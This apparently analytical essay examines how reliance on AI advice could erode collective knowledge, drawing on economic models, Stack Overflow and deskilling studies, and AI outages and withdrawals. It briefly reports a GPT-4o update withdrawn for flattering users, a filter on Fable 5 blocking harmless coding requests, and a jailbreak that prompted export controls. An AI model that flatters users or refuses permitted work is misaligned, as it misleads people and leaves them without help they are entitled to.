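In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how aquifers refill or how a disease develops, is useful to everybody. Personal knowledge, which the paper calls context-specific, concerns one case, such as the depth of one farmer's well or one patient's symptoms.

When people put effort into learning, they find out about their own case and also add a little to shared general knowledge. Each contribution is too small to benefit the person who makes it, so people ignore it when they decide how much effort to put in. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gains mainly by getting his own system running again. If he writes up the solution on a public forum, mostly other people benefit.

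AI advice suited to the user's own case replaces the effort people were making for themselves. General knowledge instead makes that effort more worthwhile. For example, the better people understand aquifers in general, the more a farmer can learn from measuring his own well.

### How the stock grows and goes out of date

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error in the community's best estimate. What people are trying to estimate keeps changing, as new diseases appear or rainfall shifts. From one period to the next, the stock follows

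$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + A} + \Sigma^2,$$

where *A* is what people's effort adds and Σ² (sigma squared) is how fast old knowledge goes out of date. Even if people knew the present state of things perfectly, next period's precision could not exceed 1/Σ².

A general judgement counts as right if it misses by no more than one unit. The chance of this is $2\Phi(\sqrt{X}) - 1$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *A* stays the same, the stock settles at

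$$X = \frac{-A + \sqrt{A^2 + 4A/\Sigma^2}}{2}.$$

The table uses a Σ² of 0.1. Its numbers are only illustrative, since the paper's model is not calibrated to any real field.

| What people add each period (*A*) | Stock where it settles (*X*) | Chance that a general judgement is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 96% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 67% |

Losing two-thirds of people's contributions lowers the accuracy of general judgements by only six percentage points here, and the decline is gradual. If *A* fell from 3 to 0.1 overnight, general judgements would still be right 92 per cent of the time after one period, 79 per cent after five and 71 per cent after ten. A government that looked only at the quality of this year's decisions might not notice much.

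### When less knowledge weakens the reason to learn

So far *A* has stayed fixed, but in the full model it depends on *X*. Personal knowledge is useful only when the general judgement is right too. When the stock falls, studying one's own case is less useful, so people study less and the stock falls further.

Whether the stock of knowledge shrinks all the way to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the benefit of further effort falls by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4. This threshold comes from comparing the effort required to maintain a small stock with the effort people would make. Cutting a small stock to a quarter halves the chance that a general judgement is right, and so halves the benefit of further effort. It also cuts the effort required to maintain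 the stock to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 4, halving the benefit cuts the effort people make to a sixteenth as well (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). With an elasticity of 5, their effort falls to one thirty-second, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 3, it falls only to an eighth, and the stock recovers.

Suppose people would add 3 each period if general judgements were always right, and AI advice then reduces the payoff to further study. The next table shows how often general judgements would be right in the long run. The numbers are again invented, and for simplicity they leave out how a person's own study reduces the value of studying more.

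| Fall in the payoff to study | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% |
| 20% | 95% | 80% |
| 25% | 94% | 64% |
| 30% | 94% | 0% |

With the low elasticity, AI advice does little harm. With the high elasticity, a small improvement in the advice can take a community's general knowledge of a subject from a low but stable level to zero. At zero, people could still have old textbooks, but their general knowledge would contain no information about current conditions.

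When elasticity is high, the outcome can also depend on how much knowledge a country starts with. If AI advice is below a certain level of precision, there is a tipping point in the stock of knowledge. A country that starts above the tipping point keeps a high stock, while one that starts below it, perhaps because its hydrologists have emigrated, drifts towards zero with the same AI system. If the advice is more precise than that level, the stock falls to zero in every country.

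### Why better advice can leave people worse off

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, good AI advice leaves nobody worse off when they receive it, but the loss comes later and falls on everyone. They find that long-run welfare rises with the precision of AI advice up to a peak and then falls, even when the elasticity is below 4.

Suppose personal judgements are right 80 per cent of the time without AI, 90 per cent with a good adviser and 95 per cent with an excellent one. Suppose general judgements are right 96, 90 and 67 per cent of the time in the same three cases. If a decision succeeds only when both are right, the success rates are 77, 81 and 64 per cent. The good adviser is worth having, but the excellent one leaves people worse off than having no adviser. The exception is if the effort people save is worth more than the additional failures.

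The reversal occurs because advice that is already accurate has little room to improve, and because each loss of general knowledge does more harm when less of it is left. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a reply to the paper, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) complain that popular summaries turned this result into a claim that more precise AI is always worse. The model also has a large range in which better AI helps.

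Better pooling of human knowledge has no such drawback. In the model, *A* is each person's effort multiplied by the number of people whose findings are pooled and by how much each unit of effort reveals. If ten villages share their well records, each can learn from ten times as many measurements without anybody measuring more. The larger stock of records then makes measuring more worthwhile. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of pooling.

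But pooling has diminishing returns. The precision of AI advice that a large community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. Expanding the pool from 1,000 to 10,000 villages would raise it by about as much as expanding from 10,000 to 100,000.

### Limiting the precision of AI advice

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make AI advice less precise by adding random noise. If the stock of general knowledge were below the tipping point, the regulator would first suppress personal AI advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves. Once the stock had recovered, it would allow advice again but permanently cap its precision at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare.

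The obvious drawback is that people would get worse advice than the system could give them. A patient might receive the wrong treatment because the advice was limited to give doctors a reason to keep studying. The paper ranks policies by average welfare over an endless future, so any harm done during a temporary ban doesn't affect the ranking. Someone who fell ill during the ban could reasonably argue that it should.

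The cap would also be hard to set. Under the paper's formulas, when the elasticity is above 4 and the pool is very large, the best precision is more than 80 per cent of the level at which collapse becomes unavoidable. A cap set a quarter too high would therefore fail to prevent collapse. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to find the right level.

Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and a country that did so alone would lose out to others. They think limits within single professions are more realistic, since several professions already restrict how people may give advice. They prefer pooling because a country can improve it without anyone else's agreement, and it would be useful even if the danger of collapse were small. Pooling seems much the stronger of the paper's two recommendations.

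### AI that makes its own discoveries

In the basic model, people are the only source of new general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this in an extension where AI-generated data add a fixed amount, *S*, each period:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + A + S} + \Sigma^2.$$

The stock can then never settle at zero. With the earlier numbers, if people stopped contributing but AI added 1 each period, general judgements would still be right 90 per cent of the time. If AI added only 0.1, the figure would be 67 per cent.

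In this extension, more precise personal advice still lowers the stock, but only because *S* stays fixed while the advice improves. But progress that makes AI a better adviser probably also makes it a better researcher. If AI's discoveries grow faster than people's contributions shrink, the stock rises. Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing, and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions any biologist can use.

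Mathematical results strengthen their case. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite an AI system that found faster ways to multiply matrices in 2022, and later systems that write proofs for software to check. These results are hard to reconcile with a model in which AI only passes knowledge on. AlphaFold fits that model a little better, because it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out by experiment.

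Mathematics is also the most favourable case for AI-generated data, which Acemoglu and colleagues expect to help most where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. A proof checker can't establish how fast an aquifer refills, so somebody has to drill a well, or at least install and maintain a sensor. An AI system might reduce the number of wells needed by choosing the best places to drill, but it would still need measurements.

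AI may also improve pooling, for example by translating and combining well records that hydrologists have not had time to read. Another extension covers this case, and the paper's conclusions still hold provided pooling does not improve too quickly as AI advice becomes more precise.

### Does advice need general knowledge behind it?

In the model, personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. The community holds this general knowledge, so each person doesn't need to have it. A patient can take the right pill without knowing any medicine, but somebody must have found out what the pill does, and somebody must notice when bacteria become resistant to it.

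The assumption does matter for the most extreme result. If knowing one's own case had even a little value by itself, people would keep studying even when general knowledge was at zero. Their study would add to general knowledge, so it could not stay at zero, but it could still settle at a level too low to be much use.

The model also treats people as identical, each learning only for personal benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every society includes experienced people whose main work is to maintain and pass on what others know. She bases this role on grandmothers, who put their effort into the survival of younger relatives. A retired surgeon who teaches, or a state geologist who measures the same wells every spring, does not stop teaching or measuring because an AI system gives good personal advice. Robbins points out that such people would remove the trap at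 zero, as AI-generated data would.

She is right about the trap, but the size of their contribution matters. If a country's geological survey added 0.1 each period and nobody else added anything, general judgements would be right two-thirds of the time. The survey would also need a budget, and a finance ministry may see little reason to pay for measurements when it can apparently get the answer from the AI system.

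### How strongly people cut their effort

An elasticity of 4 is a demanding condition, because it means people would study about a third less if the payoff to studying fell by 10 per cent. This threshold assumes that a person's contribution to general knowledge rises in proportion to their effort. If doubling effort raises the contribution by only about 40 per cent, the elasticity has to exceed 8 before collapse can sustain itself, while anything above 2 is enough if doubling effort quadruples the contribution.

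Kallel and El Louadi note that nobody has measured this elasticity, and they expect it to vary a good deal between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers must qualify, can lose their licences and may be sued, so they will probably keep learning even if AI advice is excellent. An office worker who looks things up only to finish a task may stop learning almost entirely. The MIT Stone Center summary likewise predicts that AI will erode but not eliminate collective knowledge in professions with compulsory training.

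Some evidence suggests that people explore less when they learn with AI. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT learned less than the comparison group, and their diaries suggested that they looked at fewer sources and had less say in choosing them. In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues conclude that handing mental work to AI can make it harder to learn skills, but that the risk depends on how people use it. These findings support the direction of the effect, but they don't show that it is anywhere near strong enough to cause collapse.

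People may also put the time AI saves them into harder problems. A doctor who spends less time on routine diagnoses could study unusual ones and publish what she finds. Kallel and El Louadi say that the central mechanism would fail if people regularly did this. Studies of AI at work have found that people finish tasks faster, but that does not show how they use the time they save.

### Whether the problem corrects itself

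In the basic model, AI advice stays equally precise while general knowledge decays. A real AI adviser trained on human work would probably get worse, giving people a reason to start learning again. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) builds this feedback into an economic model and predicts that AI will displace workers at first, but that workers will regain some of the work as the quality of AI's data declines. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) is less reassuring. In its simulations, a moderate amount of AI content is harmless if people also study for themselves, but heavy reliance leads to tipping points after which human skill, shared archives and eventually the AI models all decline.

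Biologists and anthropologists have studied a similar problem, called Rogers' paradox. Copying an answer takes less effort than learning it firsthand, but as more people copy, fewer check whether the answer is still true, so the population may end up no better off than if no one copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a version with AI in which the paradox disappears if people relearn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails.

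People can start relearning a skill only once they notice that something has gone wrong. A programmer whose copied code crashes can notice within minutes, but a ministry may take fifteen years to find out that its aquifer figure is wrong. By then, it may have nobody left who knows how to run a pumping test.

### Peterson's model of narrowing knowledge

People can also lose knowledge when they learn as much as before but all from the same narrow source. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community whose members choose between traditional methods and a cheaper AI process. Traditional methods draw from the full range of what is true, while the AI process leaves out everything beyond a certain distance from the centre of that range. In the default simulation, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20 per cent discount on AI content than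 with no discount.

The 2.3 depends on Peterson's settings and is not a real-world measurement. The pattern matters more for planning. If the missing cases lie equally on both sides, people can still be right about the average but badly wrong about the extremes. For example, a bell curve cut off at one standard deviation on each side keeps its average but loses almost a third of the cases. A planner who learned about rainfall from such a source would know how much rain falls in an ordinary year but would not know about the worst drought, which grain reserves are meant to cover.

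Peterson is concerned about incomplete answers as well as false ones. The Decoder reports his example of a user who asks what causes inflation and is told "monetary policy". The answer is not made up, but it leaves out other schools of economic thought. A user who hears only one explanation may come to think the others are not worth looking for.

In Peterson's model, people can prevent the narrowing by seeking out rare sources, provided they know those sources are valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues' farmer stops measuring because he has no personal reason to continue, whereas the people in Peterson's model have a reason to look further but may not know it. That makes the narrowing easier to fix, because an AI system could tell its users about minority views and little-known studies, and a good one often will if they ask.

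Human authors can also spread this narrowing of knowledge. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article about them in her own words. AI detectors would not flag the article, although its content came from the model. Writers who all relied on Google's first page of results also narrowed what was published, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that when a few models distribute most knowledge, their owners gain influence over which subjects the public thinks about.

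### Evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, provides the best evidence so far that people are contributing less. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, which Kallel and El Louadi discuss, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. This comparison helps separate ChatGPT's effect from causes that would have affected all such sites equally. Kallel and El Louadi, writing in July 2026, say the decline has continued and activity has returned to levels last seen years earlier.

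Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study, which two of them helped write, that compared subjects on Wikipedia and found that people read and wrote articles less in those where ChatGPT is a good substitute for the encyclopaedia. Vincent and Pham write in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* that Wikipedia, Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow) and the code-sharing site GitHub are losing human engagement while AI material accumulates on them.

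Fewer questions need not mean less new knowledge, because many questions on such sites repeat old ones, and an AI system that answers those saves the volunteers' time. In the earlier illustration, even if every question counted equally, cutting *A* by a quarter, from 3 to 2.25, would lower the chance of a correct general judgement only from about 96 to 95 per cent. The initial fall at Stack Overflow is therefore far from a collapse, although a decline that continues for years is more serious.

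Programmers may also be reasoning just as much as before in private chats and company documents. Kallel and El Louadi say that counts from one website cannot show whether knowledge has been lost or has moved elsewhere. Even a move does some harm, because a public answer on Stack Overflow can help a stranger ten years later, whereas an answer in a private chat helps others only if somebody publishes it or an AI company trains a later model on it. In the latter case, the company's stock of knowledge grows while the public's shrinks.

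Earlier warnings that new technologies would harm knowledge have mostly been wrong. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and Peterson recounts that in the twelfth century Yeh Meng-te blamed the spread of books for a decline in scholarship and the repetition of errors. Writing and printing still left readers to do their own reasoning. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI differs because it can do the reasoning for them, but they treat the failed predictions as a reason to start out sceptical of similar warnings about AI.

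### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Websites contain only the knowledge that people write down, so counting web pages can't measure the loss of unwritten knowledge. Hayek's "man on the spot" knows a good deal that he never writes down. For example, an old well-digger may remember which wells failed in a drought forty years ago and which only turned salty. If his apprentice asks an AI system instead of him, that knowledge is lost when he dies.

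Societies lost practical knowledge of this kind long before AI. Peterson mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe disappeared and whose durability later engineers struggled to explain. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that Britain has suffered a collapse in skilled trades. In his view, employers have less reason to train people who can easily take their skills elsewhere, unless the public pays for the training or something like a guild protects it. He offers this as a conjecture, but if he is right, knowledge can disappear when the people who would pass it on stop benefiting from doing so.

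AI may weaken that incentive further by taking over the simple tasks that beginners learn from. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes how AI at a customer-service firm captured the know-how of the best agents and passed it to new ones, who improved faster as a result. But the AI had learned from people who became good without it, which raises the question of who will supply the next generation's expertise.

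Languages with little human writing face an additional problem, because AI text can more easily outweigh it. Suppose AI produces 10 million pages a year in each of two languages with the same number of speakers. If people write 90 million pages a year in the first language and 1 million in the second, AI text makes up 10 per cent of new pages in the first and 91 per cent in the second. *Position* (2026) argues that the second situation is plausible for poorer communities, because generating text becomes cheap for everybody while human writing still depends on resources. Models could then lose information about those communities' languages and cultures first.

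AI could also preserve some of this knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that an assistant can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, or a programmer turn a quick fix into documentation. The well-digger could spend an afternoon talking into a phone, and an AI system could transcribe and translate his account and match it to the map. In the model's terms, the same effort would add more to *A*. Someone would still have to see the value of a record the system doesn't yet have, and ask him for it.

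Written records don't replace the people who can use them. Kallel and El Louadi warn that a country could import general knowledge freely while losing its own ability to produce and judge it. A dry country, for example, could buy the world's best hydrological expertise from an AI supplier and still have nobody who knows that the gauge on the northern wells has been reading high since its last repair.

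## What happens when AI fails or is withdrawn in an emergency

A country that buys its hydrological advice from an AI supplier may not miss its own hydrologists until a drought, when the advice stops coming or turns out to be wrong. Reliance on AI can fail in an emergency in four ways:

1. People cannot reach the system, because the power, the network or a data centre has failed.
2. They can reach it, but its answers are wrong because the situation is new to it.
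3. The company that runs the system withdraws it, or a government orders the company to.
4. So many people ask for help at once that the system slows down or turns them away.

No single precaution covers all four kinds of failure. A generator helps in a power cut but not when a government orders the system withdrawn. Wrong answers are the hardest failure to notice, because the system keeps responding without any warning, as the satellite receiver on the *Royal Majesty* did. But when a system is down, withdrawn or overloaded, officials usually get an error message and can start phoning people.

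### Why the emergency may cause the failure

An AI service that is unavailable for one hour in every thousand could still be unavailable for a tenth of the time that people need it most. This would happen if emergencies filled one hour in a hundred and all the failures fell in those hours. Officials therefore can't infer from the overall failure rate that the chance of losing the service during a flood is one in a thousand.

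Power cuts are the clearest example of how people can lose access to AI in an emergency. On 28 April 2025 the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and some places had no power until the next morning. Many mobile phone masts ran on batteries for a few hours and then stopped, and people bought battery-powered radios to hear the news. AI data centres abroad were working normally, but by the afternoon many people in Madrid could not reach them.

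Emergencies are also unusual, so an AI system is more likely to face conditions that were not in its training data. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from an AI weather model's training data, then had it forecast category 5 storms. The model predicted that they would be much weaker. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model did considerably better there, apparently because it had learned about such storms from other oceans. Language models may not behave similarly, but if they do, the dry country's system might cope with a drought that is new to the country but familiar in Australia. It might not cope with a drought worse than any on record.

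A crisis can give a government reasons to cut off foreign users, and it gives everybody a reason to ask for help on the same day. In the simplest model of a queue, a service that can answer *c* requests a second and receives *d* of them takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{c-d}$$

seconds over each. If *c* is 100 and 50 requests arrive each second, people wait a fiftieth of a second. If 99 arrive, they wait a full second. If 120 arrive, the queue never settles: after an hour 72,000 people are waiting, and a newcomer faces a delay of twelve minutes. Real suppliers add machines or refuse requests before it comes to that. But a supplier with enough machines for its busiest ordinary day may not have enough for a day on which a whole country wants to know if the water is safe.

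### Common causes and cascades

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, distinguishes two reasons why several services may fail together. In a common-mode failure, the services share a weakness and fail under the same conditions. In a cascade, the failure of one service helps bring down another. Both can happen at once, but two services failing on the same day does not prove that one failure caused the other.

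Planners can stop a cascade by keeping one failure from causing the next, for example by putting a generator beside a phone mast so that it still works during a power cut. This doesn't help when two AI systems both misjudge a drought because they learned from the same text, since neither error caused the other.

Amazon's cloud data centres in northern Virginia had an outage on 20 October 2025 after two automated processes interfered with each other and left an empty entry in the directory that tells computers where to find one of Amazon's databases. This single fault disrupted service for unrelated customers, including the messaging service Signal and the AI search company Perplexity. The failure also cascaded inside Amazon, because the system that starts new virtual servers depended on the database. Engineers had the database working again within three hours, but by then the server system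 had more work waiting than it could clear, and normal service took about 15 hours to return.

Cascading failures can also feed back into the system where they began. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) in which two networks that depend on each other are more fragile than either would be alone. Buldyrev and colleagues give the example of the Italian blackout of September 2003, when power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communications network, which caused more power stations to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against drawing conclusions about a real country from such models before tracing its actual dependencies and protections.

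In the dry country, a storm might cut power to the phone network while an AI system was assigning the repair crews. The crews would stop receiving instructions, which would delay the repairs and keep the network down. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can still have all its equipment and experts but be unable to get them where people need them.

### Working out how much a backup is worth

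Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a simple formula for common causes, the beta-factor model. Suppose the ministry has two safeguards, such as an AI system and a backup, and each fails with probability *p*. Suppose also that a share β (beta) of these failures comes from a cause that disables both. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

The first term is the chance of the common cause. The second is the chance that the two safeguards fail separately but at the same time. The table uses a *p* of 1 per cent, and in its last column the common cause is assumed to disable a third safeguard as well.

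| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both safeguards fail | Backup is down when the main system is down | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50% | 0.50% |

If two systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, and one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, a double failure is about eleven times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. Adding a third system exposed to the same cause lowers the risk of total failure only from 0.11 to 0.10 per cent, while halving the share of failures with a common cause lowers it to 0.06 per cent. The ministry would do better to move its existing backup onto a separate power supply than to buy another backup on the same supply.

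Nobody knows β for AI advisers. Engineers estimate it from records of past failures, but double failures are rare. An estimate for ordinary days may also be far too low for a week of floods. A ministry can still list what each safeguard needs to work: electricity, a network, a cloud company, a supplier, and a government's permission. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that the number of protections is less informative than what they depend on.

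### Outages and withdrawals since 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not stay on long enough to download a fix. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, and recovery took days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. In England many family doctors lost access to their patient records system and went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions.

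The outage did not involve an AI adviser, but it qualifies the argument that one correction to a central source can reach everybody. The correction was ready quickly but was slow to reach everybody. The doctors managed because they could still write prescriptions by hand, a skill that takes little practice to keep. Calculating groundwater allocations for a whole country by hand would be much harder.

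AI services also fail for small reasons. Banerjee's *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?* describes a Friday afternoon in July 2026 when users of Anthropic's Fable 5 model found that it had vanished from their menus or required payment credits they should not have needed. A billing error had blocked their access, though the model itself still worked. At the peak, more than 400 people reported the problem on an outage-tracking site. Anthropic applied a fix the same afternoon.

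A month earlier, a US government order had made the same model unavailable for much longer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, with immediate effect, from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

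The government was worried about a reported "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic complied, but argued that the method was narrow, that other companies' models could already do the same things, and that this was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Other companies' customers lost access too. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* quotes a notice in which Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests on to AI models, said it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return.

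The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after 19 days offline. Meanwhile, people could use Anthropic's less powerful Claude models, which the order did not cover, or switch to another company. Fable 5 had been open to the public for only days before it was withdrawn, so hardly anyone could have become dependent on it. The case is therefore poor evidence of how removal would affect a ministry that had used a model for ten years, though it is good evidence of how fast a government can remove one.

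The service had changed somewhat when users regained access. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Anthropic had added a filter that could block some harmless coding requests and temporarily capped subscribers' use of the model. One group of testers said Fable 5's score on their debugging tasks had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the system was handing many tasks to an older model. Nobody has independently confirmed those scores. If they are roughly right, a ministry that had tested the model in early June would have needed to test it again in July.

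The dry country's ministers are all foreign nationals under US law, so the order was meant to exclude them. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept the service and the ministry would have lost it. Switching to a rival might not have helped. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to release its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners. Two suppliers under one government have a common cause of failure even if they share no hardware. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement between Anthropic and Washington as a fragile truce.

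Companies also withdraw models voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, three days after releasing it, because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI restored the previous version. This was about as mild as a withdrawal can be, since the replacement was already in place and people knew how it behaved.

Dependence on an AI system makes it harder to withdraw for safety reasons. If a supplier discovers a dangerous fault while ten million people are getting their water rations through the system, the supplier has to choose between leaving the fault in place and cutting off the rations. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal right and the technical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. Switching the system off also doesn't undo its earlier mistakes, such as telling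 farmers to empty a reservoir.

### How people perform after losing AI

If the AI system fails or is withdrawn, the ministry's staff have to do the work themselves, and some recent experiments have measured how well people work after losing AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Two used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant (GPT-5) beside the questions. It had been given the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning, and all participants did three more problems alone.

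The table shows how many of those three problems people solved. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
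| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone with AI who was bad at fractions could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. The second experiment tested everybody before the AI appeared and excluded similar shares of both groups, so its gap of six percentage points is the better estimate for fractions.

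People who had lost the AI also gave up more often. They skipped 20 per cent of the final problems in the first experiment, against 11 per cent in the other group, and 8 per cent against 1 per cent in the reading test. In the second experiment the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

How well people did later seems to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more determined to begin with.

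The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows if the effect would last until the next day. Some of the gap may be missed practice rather than lost skill, since the people working alone had just done eleven or twelve fraction problems. Participants also knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, whereas a water engineer with a town to supply has a much stronger reason to keep trying.

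Longer studies of students have had similar results. Liu and colleagues cite two trials from 2025. In the first, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version designed to tutor students avoided most of this harm. In the second, by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework still did worse later.

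Students are still learning, so these trials don't show whether people who already have a skill lose it. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths, then used it for some patients and not for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

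*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before they began using it and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI was the cause, roughly one more patient in every 17 examined without it had an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would earlier have found.

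AI may not have caused the change, because nobody randomised the "before" and "after" periods and the patients may have differed between them. Doctors might also have grown more tired or busier. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that ran from 2021 to 2025. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported the results. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. It used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

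| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before having it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the system was on. Their figure of 36.3 per cent after losing it was no longer an improvement on their figure before AI once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of these seven doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase, so the result depends heavily on the other four.

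The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish range for adenomas, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with this. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from the AI. Doctors who gain nothing from a system may not be relying on it, in which case they have little to lose when it is withdrawn. I would not rely heavily on either result alone, but together they suggest that skilled people may lose some of their skill within months, though not always.

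### From individuals to institutions

None of these experiments tested a hospital or a ministry, and an institution can lose an ability through staff turnover even if no individual loses it. Suppose 8 per cent of a ministry's staff leave every year and all their replacements learn the job with AI. After ten years, only 43 per cent of the staff will have ever done the job without it, and after twenty years, only 19 per cent. A study that tests the same people before and after cannot detect this loss, because it leaves out turnover.

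Even skilled staff may be too few to handle the work an AI system was doing. If the system sets water allocations for 2,000 farms a day, and 20 officials can each work out ten a day by hand, the ministry can serve only a tenth of the farms on the first day without AI. Somebody then has to decide which farms come first, and may never have had to think about it before.

Institutions also have options that the participants in an experiment lacked. The ministry could call retired hydrologists, borrow engineers from a neighbouring country or postpone everything except drinking water. It could also tell every farm to pump 30 per cent less. This cruder rule would waste water in some places and kill crops in others, but one official could announce it on the radio in five minutes. A fair measure of dependence would compare the AI's allocations with a rule like that, not with having no fallback, which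 was the participants' situation when they lost the chatbot.

### Trust under pressure

A system that keeps running but gives wrong advice poses a different danger, because people have to notice the error and stop following the advice, possibly within minutes. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who had 30 seconds per question did very badly when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice.

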